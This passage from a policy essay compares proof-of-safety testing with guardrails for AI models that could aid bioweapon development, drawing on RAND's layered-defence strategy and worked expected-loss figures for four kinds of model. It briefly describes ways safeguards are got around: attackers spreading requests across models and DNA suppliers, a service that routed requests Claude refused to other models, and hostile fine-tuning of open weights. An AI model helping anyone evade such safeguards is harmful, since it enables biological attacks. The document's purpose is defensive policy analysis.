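DNA screening is one defence that AI developers don't control, and RAND's strategy of August 2026 includes several others. Guerra and her colleagues assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, then looked for ways to obstruct them. RAND sorts the resulting nine measures by what they do:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access.
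- One expands the screening of customers and products for the materials that a weapon requires.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks, through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks, and attribution, which means working out who was responsible.

Judged against this list, the choice between proof and guardrails is too narrow for a government. Conditions on a model's release can contribute to the access and detection measures, but they do nothing for screening, early warning, attribution or outbreak response, so a government that relied on them alone would neglect nearly half of the strategy.

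The choice between these two options is less obviously too narrow for someone deciding about one model, because they cannot build a disease surveillance system before the launch date. Other defences still affect that decision because they reduce the loss from a dangerous release. If they halved L from 100 to 50, the total expected loss would be 4 with guardrails alone, 6 with both and 7 with proof alone. So good outside defences weaken the case for holding models back. But a developer should count only the defences that exist, and RAND warns that some of its measures will take years to build.

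RAND's strategy also helps to show which attackers each option can hinder. Proof before deployment works against more kinds of attackers when it works, because a company that withholds a dangerous model denies it to novices, specialists and states. But it doesn't stop them from using a different model or stealing the withheld model's weights. Guardrails work best against novices, who need repeated help, and much less well against a trained biologist who needs only one hard question answered.

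Neither option does much to stop an insider who already has the material, or a state with its own specialists. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that well-resourced groups and states might be "immune to access controls". Governments would have to convince them that an attack would fail or that investigators would trace it to them. This may work against a state with cities and an economy to lose, but probably not against an apocalyptic group that doesn't expect to survive.

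The calculation leaves out one advantage of guardrails over proof. A company that hosts a guarded model can see suspicious requests, whereas a company that withholds its model learns nothing about the people who would have misused it. Those people may use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. RAND's researchers stress that an attacker may try several models and several DNA suppliers, and that each company sees only an ambiguous fragment of this activity. Anthropic, for example, found a service that sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Monitoring is therefore much more useful if companies pool their warnings, but that also means sharing information about innocent scientists. The companies would need strict rules about what they share and how long they keep it.

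Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group in Washington, also favoured layered defences. They found uplift hard to quantify, partly because biological data are uncertain, but many were confident that governments and companies could meaningfully reduce the risk now. Their confidence seems justified for measures that are inexpensive and easy to reverse. It is less clearly justified for withholding a model, where a wrong estimate of the danger could have serious consequences.

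### Applying the comparison to four cases

For a chatbot that the developer hosts for the public, guardrails should come first. They are aimed at the attackers they work best against, and the developer can repair them. The developer should still run the cheaper capability tests with the guardrails off, which help show how much protection the model needs. A long laboratory trial is harder to justify as a condition of release, unless the developer would withhold the model after a bad result. The case for such a trial gets stronger as models become able to cause more harm, as it did when L doubled.

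The version for vetted users has looser guardrails, so its safety depends on who gets it. It also provides much of the benefit to medicine. Axios reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, and that the general public cannot use such research abilities in Anthropic's most capable model. If vetting and monitoring removed 95% of the expected loss from an unguarded release, that loss would fall from 20 to 1, and withholding the model from these users, at a loss of 10, would make little sense. Tests of this version should use skilled participants because its users will be skilled.

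Guerra also prefers managed access to outright bans. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she cites human genome data, which researchers can already use under privacy and security controls. The precedent is encouraging, although a misused genome record harms far fewer people than a misused virus design could.

An open-weight model needs proof of safety that also covers fine-tuned versions, because few other safeguards will last after release. If the test result is unclear, the developer can host the model with guardrails instead of withholding it altogether. With the original values, the loss is 6 for hosting and 10 for publishing after a test, so publishing is better only if openness is worth more than 4. It may well be worth that for many models, but a developer should have to make that case for each one.

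Most biological design tools need a lighter approach. If a tool has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, releasing it without controls carries an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of the test alone. Guardrails would cost 2.2. A university group should therefore start with a short review of what the tool is meant to do, and run a full test only if the review finds a capability of concern. This reasoning fails if the possible loss is much larger than 100, so a tool that could help to design a pandemic virus should go straight to the full test.

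Tools that fail need more protection than they usually get now. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts the Evo models among the few design tools with any safeguards. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends classifiers for the inputs and outputs of these tools, and a check of their usage records before anyone makes the DNA. The check would let a supplier consider how a customer arrived at a design as well as the sequence itself, but only if the tool kept trustworthy records.

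How well restrictions on design tools work also depends on the guardrails on chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum warns that advanced general models may become able to use public papers and software to reproduce some functions of a restricted tool, or help users restore abilities that the tool's developers removed. Tests of a hosted chatbot should therefore include tasks that involve specialised tools.

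| Case | Evidence required before release | Controls after release | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | Capability tests with guardrails off, and outside attacks on the guardrails | Wide biology block, monitoring and a deadline for repairs | Release with the strongest guardrails, but withhold if it is unclear whether they work |
| Its version for vetted users | Tests with skilled users, and a check of the vetting process | Access limited to each project's needs, with monitoring and an appeal for refused applicants | Start with a few laboratories and widen access slowly |
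| Open-weight model | Proof that the model stays below a fixed threshold even after hostile fine-tuning | Few that last; hosting companies can add checks for their own users | Host the model and do not publish the weights |
| Biological design tool | A short review for every tool, and a full test for those with a capability of concern | None for most; a secure server and vetted access for those that fail, plus DNA screening | Keep the tool on a server for vetted users until a better test exists |
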